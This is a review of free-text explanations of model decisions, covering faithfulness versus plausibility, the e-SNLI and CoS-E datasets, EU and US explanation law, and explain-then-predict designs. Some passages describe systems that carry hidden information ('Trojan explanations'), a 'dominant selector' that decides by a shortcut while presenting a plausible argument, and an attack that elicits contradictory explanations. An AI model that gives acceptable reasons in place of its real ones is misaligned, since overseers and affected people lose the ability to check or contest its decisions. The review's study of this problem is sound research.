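# Natural-language explanations of model decisions: whether they report the model's reasoning, and whether they improve accuracy

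## What it means for a model to explain its decision

A machine-learning model takes an input, such as a photograph or a pair of sentences, and returns a prediction. Developers can also train or prompt a model to write a sentence or two about why it made that prediction. Researchers call this text a free-text explanation, a natural-language explanation or a rationale.

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) gives two explanations for why an image classifier might label a photograph of a water bird a Western Grebe. One is "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation", where a filter is a part of the network that responds to one visual pattern. The other is "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes". The first describes what influenced the classifier, but would mean little to a birdwatcher. The second gives a good reason for the label,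 which a birdwatcher could check against the photograph. Both can be true, but the classifier may also have made no use of the eyes. If it responded to the water instead, for example, the red eyes would still be a good reason to call the bird a grebe, even though they had nothing to do with the prediction.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) follows an earlier review in sorting textual explanations into three classes. A highlight marks the words of the input that mattered most. A structured explanation has a prescribed form, such as a chain of facts that leads to the answer. A free-text explanation is not limited to the input's words or to a prescribed form. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) use the line "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" to illustrate a model that sorts film reviews into positive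 and negative. A highlight could mark "best", while a free-text explanation could add that critics like a comedy to surprise them, which the line does not say. Siegel and colleagues chose to study free text partly because a model may draw on background knowledge that a highlight cannot show. However, Madsen and colleagues observe that more abstract explanations are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less. A highlight at least identifies specific words, so anyone can delete them to see whether the prediction changes.

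### Justifying a decision and reporting it

The distinction between the two grebe sentences predates neural networks. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules from a specialist field. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) recount in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that the explanation facilities of these systems were meant to put a program's internal goals and strategies into words. One such program, MIT's Digitalis Therapy Advisor, recommended doses of a heart drug that is poisonous in slight excess.

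Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, described two ways of making a program like this explain itself. Programmers could store a ready-made sentence beside each part of the code, but the sentence would become wrong if someone changed the code without updating it. Alternatively, a routine could translate the code into English, which guaranteed that the explanation matched the code. The translation for calcium was roughly this: if the patient's serum calcium is above 10, or the patient receives calcium intravenously, set the reduction factor to 0.75. This described exactly what the program did, but it did not tell a physician why the dose should fall. The reason is that excess calcium, like digitalis itself, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. The translations were also cluttered with record-keeping steps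 that only the computer needed. When medical students and fellows tried the program in 1979, one of them asked why a dose was temporarily reduced, and the translated code did not include the reason.

The programmer had known the medical reason for the rule but left it out because the rule works without it. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) therefore had another program write the advisor. This automatic programmer started from abstract goals, drew on one store of medical facts and another of treatment methods, and recorded every step from goal to code. Explanation routines then used the record to justify the advice. The reasons they gave for why the advice was medically sound were also the reasons the code had the form it had.

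Later usage dropped that second half. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses a definition from Biran and Cotton, who had surveyed explanation in machine learning. In their definition, a justification explains why a decision is good but does not necessarily aim to explain the actual decision-making process. Miller notes that if an explanation is meant to win a user's trust, persuading the user that the decision is correct may matter more than conveying its true cause. But the user presumably asked in order to understand the decision.

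In work on images, Hendricks and colleagues distinguished "introspection" explanations, which describe how a model arrives at its output, from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visual evidence fits that output. They built a justification system because they thought people without knowledge of computer vision would find it more useful. Their sentence generator received features of the image and the predicted species. It learned from descriptions of bird photographs written by people who were describing the birds, not explaining a classifier's decision. Training encouraged the generator to match these descriptions word by word and to include enough detail for a separate text classifier to recover the correct species from the sentence alone. Neither objective depends on whether the bird classifier used the features that the sentence mentions, so a generator could meet both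 perfectly without revealing anything about the classifier.

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016), in *Attentive Explanations*, kept the two terms and tried to build a model that gave both kinds of explanation. The model answers a question about an image and then writes a justification. Each step has its own attention map, a set of weights indicating which regions of the image fed into that step. Asked what the person was doing in each of two photographs, the model correctly answered "Skiing" both times. While it produced the answer, its attention was on the skis and the legs. While it produced the justification, its attention moved to other evidence, and the sentences mentioned a mountain in one case and a hill and clothing in the other. So a single model can use different evidence to answer a question and to justify its answer.

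Two photographs illustrate this possibility but don't measure how common it is. By 2021 it was standard to classify systems by whether they offered introspection or justification, as *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets* (2021) does. Attention maps were meant to supply the introspection, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, cite several studies that cast doubt on whether attention reflects what drives a prediction. They conclude that nobody should assume without evidence that a method reveals a model's reasoning, even when the method is part of the model.

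### Plausible and faithful

Later papers often return to Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions of "plausible" and "faithful", though the two did not coin the terms. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its output. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), states that an explanation can be convincing even if it is unfaithful or the prediction is wrong. Whether an argument is correct does not depend on any model, so a correct argument for the right answer is not necessarily a faithful explanation, and *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns against confusing the two.

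An example from Siegel and colleagues shows that an explanation can be faithful even when the answer is arguably wrong. They gave Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, an item from e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with human-written explanations. The model had to decide whether "Three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses" entails, contradicts or leaves open the claim "The horses are scrawny". Its explanation was that the horses could be scrawny or not. The researchers then inserted the word "joyous" before "horses". This moved about 70 percentage points of probability between the three labels, and the new explanation read "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." Joyous horses can be scrawny, but the explanation includes the word that changed the prediction. The researchers know that this word changed it because they altered nothing else. To that extent the explanation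 is faithful, and it shows a reader where the model went wrong. Inserting a word cannot show whether the model internally made anything like the inference from "joyous" to "not scrawny".

Jacovi and Goldberg use a fictional system to show how an explanation of a right answer can be convincing but unfaithful. Beside each prediction, the system shows a heat map that highlights words according to a score. The map highlights random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the maps with content words more convincing, so they rely more on the right predictions and make better decisions. But every map is random, so none of them carries any information about the model's reasoning. The system is unrealistic because it would have to distinguish its right predictions from its wrong ones, but the mechanism is more plausible. If explanations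 look even slightly better when the model is right, users will make better decisions with them, even if the explanations have nothing to do with how the model works.

The authors worry mainly about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. The judge may also be unable to tell that the explanation is unfaithful. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that users may be unable to distinguish an explanation drawn from the decision process from a rationalisation after the fact.

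Asking people to rate explanations therefore does not test faithfulness. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge that would not need the explanation, so the ratings measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out comparing explanations with the correct answers, because a model's mistakes need explaining too, and the correct answer only indicates what the model should have done.

Plausibility and faithfulness can still go together in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared plausibility scores with a measure of faithfulness based on activation patching, a technique that swaps a model's internal values between runs to find which ones matter. The two correlated positively, more strongly on a common-sense task than on e-SNLI. The paper urges caution because the sample was small. The plausibility scores also came from another language model, OpenAI's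 GPT-4o, which is at best a stand-in for human readers.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, and a critic will always be able to find some input where the two differ. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs than whether it is faithful at all. Researchers still don't agree on how to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the current measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models. It calls faithfulness "an open validation problem".

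### How a language model writes an explanation

Most of the explanations in later research come from language models. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A simple procedure then picks a token, either the most probable or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This goes on until the model produces a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text w₁, …, w_T after an input x is therefore a product:

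p(w₁, …, w_T | x) = p(w₁ | x) · p(w₂ | x, w₁) · … · p(w_T | x, w₁, …, w_{T−1})

The 2016 bird system already wrote its sentences word by word. In a classification task, the model's answer is also one or more tokens, so researchers can read off the probabilities of the competing labels. Siegel and colleagues used these probabilities to measure how much the word "joyous" shifted the model's answer.

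The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. To obtain explanations, they can then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the task, here inputs with their labels and explanations. This changes the weights. Or they can leave the weights unchanged and rely on the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. A prompt may contain instructions and the question, and often in-context examples, which are solved cases for the model to imitate. Siegel and colleagues used a prompt with a brief description of the dataset, 20 randomly chosen training examples with their labels and explanations, and then the new case.

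With either method, the model learns to imitate explanations that people wrote to argue for the correct label, without seeing how the model worked. Siegel and colleagues point out that a label may have several equally valid justifications, and that a model may instead have relied on a spurious correlation, a pattern in the data that happens to accompany the label. Even then, its most likely output may be the sort of argument a person would give. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg hold that when a text generator learns from human explanations, its explanations are mainly plausible, and nothing guarantees that they are faithful.

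Each token depends only on the tokens before it, so an explanation that comes after the answer cannot have influenced it, but may still describe accurately what did. Siegel and colleagues call this explanatory faithfulness, meaning that the text reflects the model's decision-making process. Causal faithfulness also requires the prediction to depend on the text. The text must then come before the answer, as it does in chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. Even then, the answer may not depend on the reasoning, because the question is still in the model's input and the model may give the same answer to it regardless of the reasoning in between.

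### Two questions

One question about free-text explanations is whether they describe how the model reached its answer or only justify that answer. Another is whether producing them, training on them or reading them makes answers more accurate. A good result on one question does not imply a good result on the other. The random heat maps improve people's decisions even though they are not faithful, and the remark about joyous horses correctly identifies what produced a bad answer without improving it. Training on human arguments might likewise teach a model something about the task, as worked solutions help a student, without making its explanations more accurate reports of how it works.

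Whether an explanation reports a model's reasoning and whether it improves accuracy are related questions when the model writes the explanation before its prediction. If the prediction depends on that text, better reasoning in the text should lead to better answers. Researchers have to test whether a given model works this way. A rise in accuracy is weak evidence that it does, since accuracy can rise for other reasons.

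## Why explanations are wanted and how the datasets are made

A model can reach the right answer for a bad reason, and developers want explanations partly to catch this. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, give the example of a classifier that separated documents about Christianity from documents about atheism with 94% accuracy. It relied on words in the headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". An explanation would have exposed this only if it had mentioned the headers. A person defending the label "Christianity" would more likely point to a passage about prayer, and a model that had learned to write such defences would probably do the same. Readers would find the explanation convincing and miss the fault. Similarly, if a hiring model marks applicants down for their address but its explanations mention their short work history, they won't reveal this bias to the developer.

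*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) lists debugging, measuring bias and checking robustness among the uses of models that explain individual predictions. It calls these explanations "justifications", but for all three uses the developer needs information about the model, not just an argument that its answer is right.

People who oversee AI systems usually need to know the system's real reasons. Someone who must approve a system's proposal wants to know whether it rests on a consideration they would reject, and this check fails if the system gives an acceptable reason in place of the real one. An exception is when the system gives an argument that the overseer can verify completely, but few decisions about people come with such arguments. For example, a reviewer who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can check the steps of a proof without knowing how the model found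 it.

What a user needs from an explanation depends on what they want to rely on. A birdwatcher who wants to know whether one bird is a grebe can look for the red eyes that the explanation mentions, and this helps whether or not the classifier used them. Before running the classifier on a thousand photographs, the birdwatcher also needs to know what it responds to, because a classifier that responds to water may fail on a grebe standing on land. Camburu and colleagues argued, with reliability in mind, for explanations in ordinary language, which end users can readily understand. But a readable explanation is evidence of a reliable model only if it is also faithful to the model's reasoning.

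A good justification is enough only when the purpose of an explanation is to teach. Camburu and colleagues start from the observation that people don't learn only from labelled examples, but also seek a conceptual understanding of the task, which explanations help them reach. A label gives a model only the correct category, while a sentence can also identify which words matter and what background knowledge connects them. When a person writes this sentence for a training set, there is no model decision to report, so the sentence only has to be correct and informative, like a worked solution in a textbook.

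### What the law requires

People who want to contest a decision especially need a faithful explanation. If a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because of her income, when its model relied on her address, she may spend months raising her income and then be refused again. She also won't learn that she might have had grounds for a discrimination complaint.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in court papers, after the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria automatically rated her as not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. The information CK received included a score that indicated very good credit. Dun & Bradstreet also said it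 had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. None of this explained the refusal, and the Viennese court that heard her case saw clear indications that the information was false. The court also pointed out that any company could supply false information if nobody can check it.

The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what the company owed her. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful, so even a good argument that the refusal was reasonable would not be enough. The Court reasoned that she could not fully use her right to express her view and contest the decision unless she understood the reasons for it.

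Faithfulness alone is not enough either. The Court ruled out handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must still explain its system, however complex it is. Swartout's translated program code was also inadequate, because it matched what the program did but left out the medical reason. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This explanation uses a counterfactual, a version of the input with something altered, like the sentence into which Siegel and colleagues inserted "joyous".

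CK still could not easily check the explanation for herself. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought she would need a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, which would involve other people's data. When a company believes the information contains other people's data or trade secrets, the Court requires it to give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An official may therefore be able to compare the explanation with the system even when the customer can't.

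American lenders have a similar duty. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons. Its official commentary requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a few words about each reason can be enough.

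The EU's AI Act has added a right that also covers decisions in which a person acts on a system's output. As currently worded in *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, it applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. People who consider that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An explanation that misdescribed the system's role would clearly fail. "Main elements of the decision" is vaguer, and an organisation might try to satisfy it with a list of respectable considerations. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues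 that explanations must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively, and by that standard such a list would not be enough.

It is not entirely clear when people can start using Article 86. The amending regulation that the Council of the European Union (2026) adopted with the European Parliament kept the Act's general date of application at 2 August 2026 and did not postpone Article 86, so on the wording of the Act the right already applies. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules for classifying systems as high-risk among the postponed provisions. For the systems that Article 86 covers, these rules start on 2 December 2027. The amended Act also generally exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. Until December 2027, therefore, someone in the EU who wants to contest a fully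 automated refusal has a firmer basis in the GDPR. In any case, Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

### The making of e-SNLI

People need faithful explanations to find faults in a system, oversee it or contest its decisions. Most of the datasets used to train models to explain themselves contain justifications instead, because of how researchers collected them.

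Camburu and colleagues began with SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and a label records whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Models could get many labels right without comparing the two sentences, because some words, such as "nobody" and "sleeping", appear mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premise. In an earlier study, a model labeled 67% of pairs correctly without seeing the premise. Camburu and colleagues expected explanations to be harder to produce this way. When they trained a model to write explanations from the hypothesis alone, it explained only about 7 of the first 100 pairs correctly, while a similar model labeled 66 of them correctly.

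Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the explanations. Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, and had to explain why the label was correct. In one pair, the premise was that an adult dressed in black holds a stick, the hypothesis was that an adult is walking away empty-handed, and the label was "contradiction". The worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

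The task had two steps. Workers first highlighted the words that they considered essential for the label. The rules for highlighting depended on the label:

- For entailment, workers had to mark at least one word in the premise.
- For contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence.
- For neutral pairs, they could mark words only in the hypothesis, which usually contains the unsupported detail.

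Workers then wrote an explanation using the highlighted words. Only half of these words had to keep their exact spelling, because a stricter rule might have produced ungrammatical sentences. Workers also had to use some words they had not highlighted, since a correct explanation should state how the highlighted words are connected. Software in the browser rejected explanations of fewer than three tokens and copies of either sentence.

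The researchers asked workers for explanations that made sense without the original pair, so "Anyone can knit, not just women" was better than "It cannot be inferred they are women". Workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was missing from the premise when the label was entailment, but one reason was enough for the other two labels. The researchers collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation or test pair.

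Many workers passed the software's checks without explaining anything by filling in a template such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". The researchers listed these templates, searched the whole dataset for explanations that differed from one of them by fewer than ten edits, and had new explanations written for the matches, which made up 11% of the total.

Camburu and colleagues graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand, giving partial credit to those that included only some of the required reasons. The overall error rate was 9.62%, with rates of 7.26% for neutral pairs, 9.38% for contradictions and 19.55% for entailments. They attribute the higher rate for entailments to two causes. Workers had an incentive to write little, so they often gave one reason when the pair needed several. Many hypotheses also repeated most of the premise, which left little to explain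 beyond restating it.

Altogether, 6,325 workers wrote an average of 86 explanations each. (Wiegreffe and Marasović give the average as 860, but that would imply more than five million explanations.) The standard deviation was 403, so a small number of workers must have written far more than the rest.

Even correct explanations of the same pair could differ a lot. The researchers compared the third explanation for each test pair with the other two using BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, and the score was 22.51 out of 100. Explanations generated by one of their models scored 22.40, yet only about a third of those the researchers checked by hand were correct. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task.

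The wording of an explanation usually reveals which label the worker was defending. A classifier that saw only the explanations identified the label for 96.83% of the test set. Good explanations should reveal the label to some extent, because the reasons for a contradiction ought to indicate a contradiction. But a phrase such as "does not imply" can suggest the neutral label before the reader has considered any reasons, which researchers call label leakage. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe a later analysis by Camburu and colleagues, which found that the explanations still largely followed 28 label-specific templates, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment. Wiegreffe and Marasović don't regard every template as a fault, since people may naturally explain entailment in a few standard ways. They recommend that researchers find out how people explain a task before setting rules for collecting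 explanations.

### Other datasets

Their review covers 65 datasets of human explanations for language tasks and for tasks that combine language with images. It gives these figures for e-SNLI and five other collections of free-text explanations, all from paid online workers:

| Dataset | What the workers explained | Items | Explanations per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | The relation between two sentences | about 569,000 | 1 or 3 |
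| CoS-E, version 1.11 | Answers to common-sense questions | 10,962 | 1 |
| ECQA | Answers to common-sense questions | 10,962 | 1 |
| VQA-X | Answers to questions about images | 28,180 | 1 or 3 |
| ACT-X | Activities in images | 18,030 | 3 |
| BDD-X | The behaviour of a car on the road | about 26,000 | 1 |

CoS-E was collected in much the same way as e-SNLI, but with far fewer instructions for the workers. They saw a multiple-choice question with its correct answer, highlighted relevant words in the question and wrote a short explanation. Software checked that they had highlighted something, written at least four words and not just copied the question or the answer choices. Later checks missed many poor explanations. In version 1.11, "rivers flow trough valleys" [sic] is the explanation for 529 different questions. "Health complications" appears 134 times, once as the reason people fill a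 printer with ink. Another 522 explanations are variants of "this word is the most relevant". Together, these three groups make up about 11% of the dataset.

Wiegreffe and Marasović think that a single worker probably pasted the sentence about rivers. Some researchers have considered the dataset unusable. CoS-E's creators acknowledged that many explanations remained noisy but found the quality sufficient for their purposes. A model may still learn something useful when one explanation in nine is bad, but scoring its explanations against these texts would penalise it for not reproducing the sentence about rivers. Label leakage is also a problem, because 58% of the explanations in the earlier version 1.0 contain the correct answer. ECQA is another set of explanations for common-sense questions and has as many explanations as version 1.11 of CoS-E.

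Park, Hendricks and colleagues built VQA-X and ACT-X to teach models to justify answers about images. ACT-X has several explanations for each activity. This matters because comparison with a single explanation can unfairly penalise an equally good explanation that mentions something else. BDD-X extends the approach to driving. Its workers explained why a car in a video slowed down or turned, but they were not the drivers, so they had to infer the reason from what was visible on the road.

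### Defending someone else's label

Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that researchers often ask workers to explain labels that a system or other people have assigned, assuming that the worker agrees with the label or at least finds it likely. But studies have shown that people sometimes disagree about the label, for SNLI-style sentence pairs among other tasks. The explanation of someone who doubts the label may be "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". Wiegreffe and Marasović would prefer the same person to supply both the label and the explanation. Where that is impossible, they suggest at least asking whether the worker agrees with the label.

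VCR is a dataset of about 290,000 explanations of answers to questions about images. Each worker wrote a question, its answer and the reason for the answer. Workers had to pass a qualifying exam, and the lead researcher reviewed their work every 48 hours. The reasons average 16 words, and almost all are unique. Researchers later judged them highly plausible. Because the workers explained answers they had chosen themselves, their reasons are better evidence of why a person gave an answer than reasons written for someone else's answer, but they do not explain a model's decisions.

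For some tasks, collecting explanations carefully may not help much. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that people can struggle to explain how to detect deception or predict reoffending, even after intensive training. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge involves predicting reoffending, and a dataset for that task might not contain good justifications.

Workers on e-SNLI received a label and looked for an argument that supported it. Their explanations therefore don't report how a model or the workers themselves arrived at the label. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of these explanations learns to argue for the label it has predicted, even when that label is wrong.

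According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, researchers use human explanations for three purposes. The first is to give a model extra information so that it performs a task better. Justifications suit this purpose if they are correct, although they may not improve accuracy. The second is to train models to explain their own predictions, which encourages plausible explanations but not faithful ones. The third is to evaluate a model's explanations by comparing them with human ones, which Wiegreffe and Marasović describe as a test of plausibility.

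### When language models write the explanations

People annotated more than 90% of the datasets in the 2021 review. Language models can now do much of this work. Camburu and colleagues needed thousands of workers to write enough explanations to train a model, but Siegel and colleagues obtained explanations from Llama 2 70B by putting 20 training examples in the prompt. Developers can also have a large model write explanations for a whole dataset and then train a smaller model on them, a form of distillation.

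Having a language model write the explanations avoids the faults that arise when workers try to save time, but it may introduce others. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite evidence that when only a few people write a dataset, models can overfit to those people's habits. If a single language model writes every explanation, its habits could affect the whole dataset. Earlier attempts to do without human writers also suggest caution. VQA-E contains explanations generated automatically from image captions, and a later study found them notably less plausible than VCR's. e-SNLI-VE reuses explanations from e-SNLI but replaces each premise, originally a photo caption, with the photo itself. The people who wrote the hypotheses had never seen the photos, so the change introduced many errors. Language models can produce drafts cheaply, but people still need to check them. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend collecting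 a draft and having people edit it.

If developers give a language model the correct label and ask for a reason, the model explains an answer it did not choose, as workers on e-SNLI did. If it chooses the answer itself, its explanation could describe its own reasoning, though researchers would have to test this. A smaller model trained on the explanation still learns to imitate another model's account, and may reach the same answer in a different way.

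## How a model produces an explanation with its prediction

Human explanations teach a model what an explanation should look like, but how the model's own explanation relates to its prediction depends on how developers connect the two, especially which comes first and what information goes into each. In the diagrams below, arrows point from a component's input to its output.

### A separate explainer

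input → label; input + label → explanation

The simplest arrangement leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second model to explain its labels. Suppose one classifier recognises grebes by their red eyes and another by the water around them, and both label a photograph correctly. An explainer that receives only the photograph and the label has the same inputs in both cases, so it cannot determine which feature the classifier used. Its explanation may be right about one of the classifiers, but nothing in the arrangement makes this likely.

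Such an explainer can still write good arguments. In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) built one as a baseline for SNLI. The classifier labeled 91.49% of the test pairs correctly, and annotators judged an average of 81.4 of the first 100 explanations correct. The explainer received only the label from the classifier, so the quality of its explanations is not evidence that they report the classifier's reasoning faithfully.

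Developers can also give the explainer the classifier's internal features, which are the numbers the classifier computes from the input to produce a label. These features contain some information about the decision, but the explainer may not use them if it also receives the input and the label. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* tested this by removing redundant inputs from the explainer in a system that works with images and text. On e-SNLI-VE, the words that mattered for the explanation then became more similar to those that mattered for the prediction. The similarity did not improve for images in e-SNLI-VE, or for either words or images in VQA-X.

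### Predict-then-explain

input → features → label; features + label → explanation

The first e-SNLI model that produced both labels and explanations had this structure. Camburu and colleagues started from InferSent, an existing model that reads the premise and the hypothesis separately and turns each into a list of 4,096 numbers, u and v. It combines them into one set of features:

f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v]

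The last two parts are the differences and the products of corresponding numbers. A classifier turns f into a probability for each of the three labels. The researchers added a decoder, a network that writes the explanation word by word. It receives f at every step and the label as its first word. This label is the correct one during training and the classifier's prediction afterwards.

Classifier and decoder learn together by minimising a joint loss:

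L = αL_label + (1 − α)L_explanation

L_label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. L_explanation is the sum of the same quantity over every word of the human explanation. This makes it much larger than L_label, so the weight α (between 0 and 1) balances the two. The researchers tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6.

Neither part of the loss compares the explanation with how the classifier uses f. The features carry information about both sentences, and the decoder may use parts of them that the classifier doesn't. Sharing features therefore makes it possible for the explanation to reflect the decision but doesn't guarantee it. The explanation also can't have influenced the label of the pair it explains, although training on explanations may have changed how the model processes sentences in general.

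Over five training runs, InferSent labeled an average of 84.01% of the test pairs correctly, and the model that also wrote explanations averaged 83.96%. Accuracy varied by about a quarter of a point between runs, so producing explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy. The researchers also read the explanations for the first 100 test pairs. The model labeled 80 of these pairs correctly, but its explanations for those 80 scored only 34.68% for correctness, counting partial credit. However, the researchers had chosen α and the size of the decoder by label accuracy alone, because they wanted to know how well a model could justify its labels without losing accuracy. A version chosen for the quality of its explanations might have written better ones.

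Explanations were much harder to get right than labels in the hypothesis-only test, and the same was true on other datasets. The researchers applied the trained model, without further training, to two other sets of sentence pairs, SICK-E and MultiNLI. It labeled 53.54% and 57.16% of pairs correctly, compared with 53.27% and 57% for InferSent, but these gains are smaller than the variation between runs. Among the correctly labeled pairs that the researchers checked, 30.64% of explanations were correct for SICK-E and 1.92% for MultiNLI, where most were nonsense or off-topic. The classifier could evidently label a pair correctly even when the decoder could not write a sensible explanation.

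The researchers also reused the part of the model that turns sentences into numbers for ten other language tasks, such as judging film reviews. It did significantly better than InferSent on four tasks and worse on one, all by small margins. A control model trained to reproduce the two sentences instead of explaining them did worse than InferSent on six tasks and better on two. The gains therefore probably came from the explanations, not just from learning to generate text.

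### Explain-then-predict

input → explanation → label

Camburu and colleagues also reversed the order, with two separately trained networks. The first wrote an explanation from the sentence pair without receiving a label, and the second chose a label from the explanation alone. They built the first network with and without attention, which lets the decoder look back at individual words in both sentences. The table compares all the models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the words of the human explanations, so lower is better.

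| Model | Label accuracy | Perplexity | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent, no explanations | 84.01% | – | – |
| Predict-then-explain | 83.96% | 10.58 | 34.68% |
| Explain-then-predict | 81.59% | 8.95 | 49.8% |
| Explain-then-predict with attention | 81.71% | 6.1 | 64.27% |

Label accuracy fell by more than two points and the explanations improved considerably, but the new order does not account for all of the improvement. The explain-then-predict networks trained only on explanations, and the researchers selected them by perplexity instead of label accuracy. Attention, which they added without changing the order, accounts for about half of the total improvement. The percentages of correct explanations also come from one training run per model and the same 100 pairs. For predict-then-explain, the paper states that it counted only the correctly labeled pairs. It does not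 state this explicitly for explain-then-predict, although Kumar and Talukdar read the 64.27% in the same way.

This order guarantees that the label depends on the explanation, since the second network receives nothing else. Camburu and colleagues concluded that when such a model predicts the correct label, there is more reason to trust that it did so for the right reasons. Kumar and Talukdar disagree, arguing that a network trained to explain the correct label must first work out that label, at least implicitly. The wording of e-SNLI explanations usually reveals the label, so the second network may only need to recognise the wording. The first network would then have chosen the label before writing anything, and its explanation would be much like one written after the prediction.

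A label can depend on the text of an explanation even when the argument in it is unsound. In one e-SNLI test pair, the premise is that a doctor and her assistant look through medical manuals, and the hypothesis is that a man is eating a sandwich. The model with attention wrote that nobody can look at "a medical and a book" simultaneously, and from this the second network correctly chose "contradiction". The explanation is false and mentions neither the man nor the sandwich, so it isn't a good reason for the label. But saying that someone cannot do two things at the same time is a standard way of explaining contradictions in e-SNLI, and this was probably enough for the network to choose the right label.

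*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* uses the term "Trojan explanations" for explanations that carry information in ways their readers would not expect. It examines systems in which one component selects words, called highlights, and another predicts from those words alone. In one system for film reviews, a separate classifier could predict the decision 69% of the time from only the positions of the selected words, compared with 50% by chance. This doesn't prove that the system used the positions, but nothing in its design prevented it from doing so.

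The paper also describes a "dominant selector", which makes its decision from one part of the text but passes on another part that will lead the predictor to the same decision. A system that writes free text could do the same. It might choose "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains "sleeping", a word that often appears with that label in SNLI, and then write a plausible argument about the premise. The predictor would rely on that argument, but the reader would not learn about the shortcut.

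*Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) provides more evidence that the e-SNLI model could produce arguments on demand. The researchers trained a network to generate a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation. For each test pair, they took the explanation from the model with attention, wrote statements that contradicted it and used the network to find hypotheses that might lead the model to produce those statements. For example, the model explained one hypothesis about a snowboarder with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside". The researchers estimate that they found about 443 such pairs of explanations with realistic hypotheses, a success rate of 4.51%. They caution that inconsistency does not prove unfaithfulness, since the model may really have decided the two cases on contradictory grounds. *KNOW How to Make Up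 Your Mind!* (2023) later proposed a faster, more general version of this attack.

Basing the label on the explanation alone also reduces accuracy. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, give the example of a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The options are to have fun, "tasty" and indigestion, and the human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". The second network has to choose between the options without the question as input.

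To measure how much this matters, the researchers compared models that received only a human explanation with models that also received the original input. For e-SNLI, adding the input raised accuracy only from 97.67% to 98.72%, probably because the workers had to write explanations that made sense on their own. For version 1.11 of CoS-E, the collection of explained common-sense questions, it raised accuracy from 68.63% to 80.84%. Developers can avoid this loss by giving the second network both the input and the explanation, but the network can then ignore the explanation.

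### One explanation for each label

input → one explanation per label; input + explanations → label

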